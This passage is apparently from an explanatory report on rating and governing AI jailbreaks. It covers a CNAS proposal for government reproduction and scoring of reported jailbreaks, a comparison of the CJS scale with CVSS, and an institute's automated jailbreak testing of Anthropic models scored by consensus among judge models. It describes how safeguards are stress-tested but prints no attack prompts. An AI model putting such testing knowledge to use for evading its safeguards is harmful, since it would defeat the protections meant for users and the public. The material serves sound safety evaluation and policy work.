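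CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA should receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variations, test them on other companies' models and rate the risk. It suggested four axes that differ somewhat from Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, how many people could use it, and its "depth", meaning whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long job by an AI agent. The depth axis would record the difference between the UK institute's quick success with single questions and its trouble with complete attacks. The CJS scale has no separate axis for this.

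Reproducing the jailbreak on several models would have settled much of the argument about Fable 5 within days. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and the NSA had reportedly lobbied for one. It would be better for a testing body with no power over releases to publish a score and its reasons, and for the government to then decide what to do. The developer would still have to provide access and records, because nobody else can see how often people have used a jailbreak.

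Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the CJS scale with CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws, which has been in use for about two decades. Jailbreaks are harder to rate in that a company can retrain a classifier without telling anyone, whereas a software flaw stays the same until someone changes the program. A jailbreak's score should therefore include a date and the exact version of the safeguards.

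Outsiders have continued to test Anthropic's models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The institute made hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts across 7,826 harmful goals, and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful. Because the same judges scored all three models, the comparison is fairer than one between companies' own figures. But such judgments would not have resolved the dispute over Amazon's report, which was about whether the answers gave attackers anything new.
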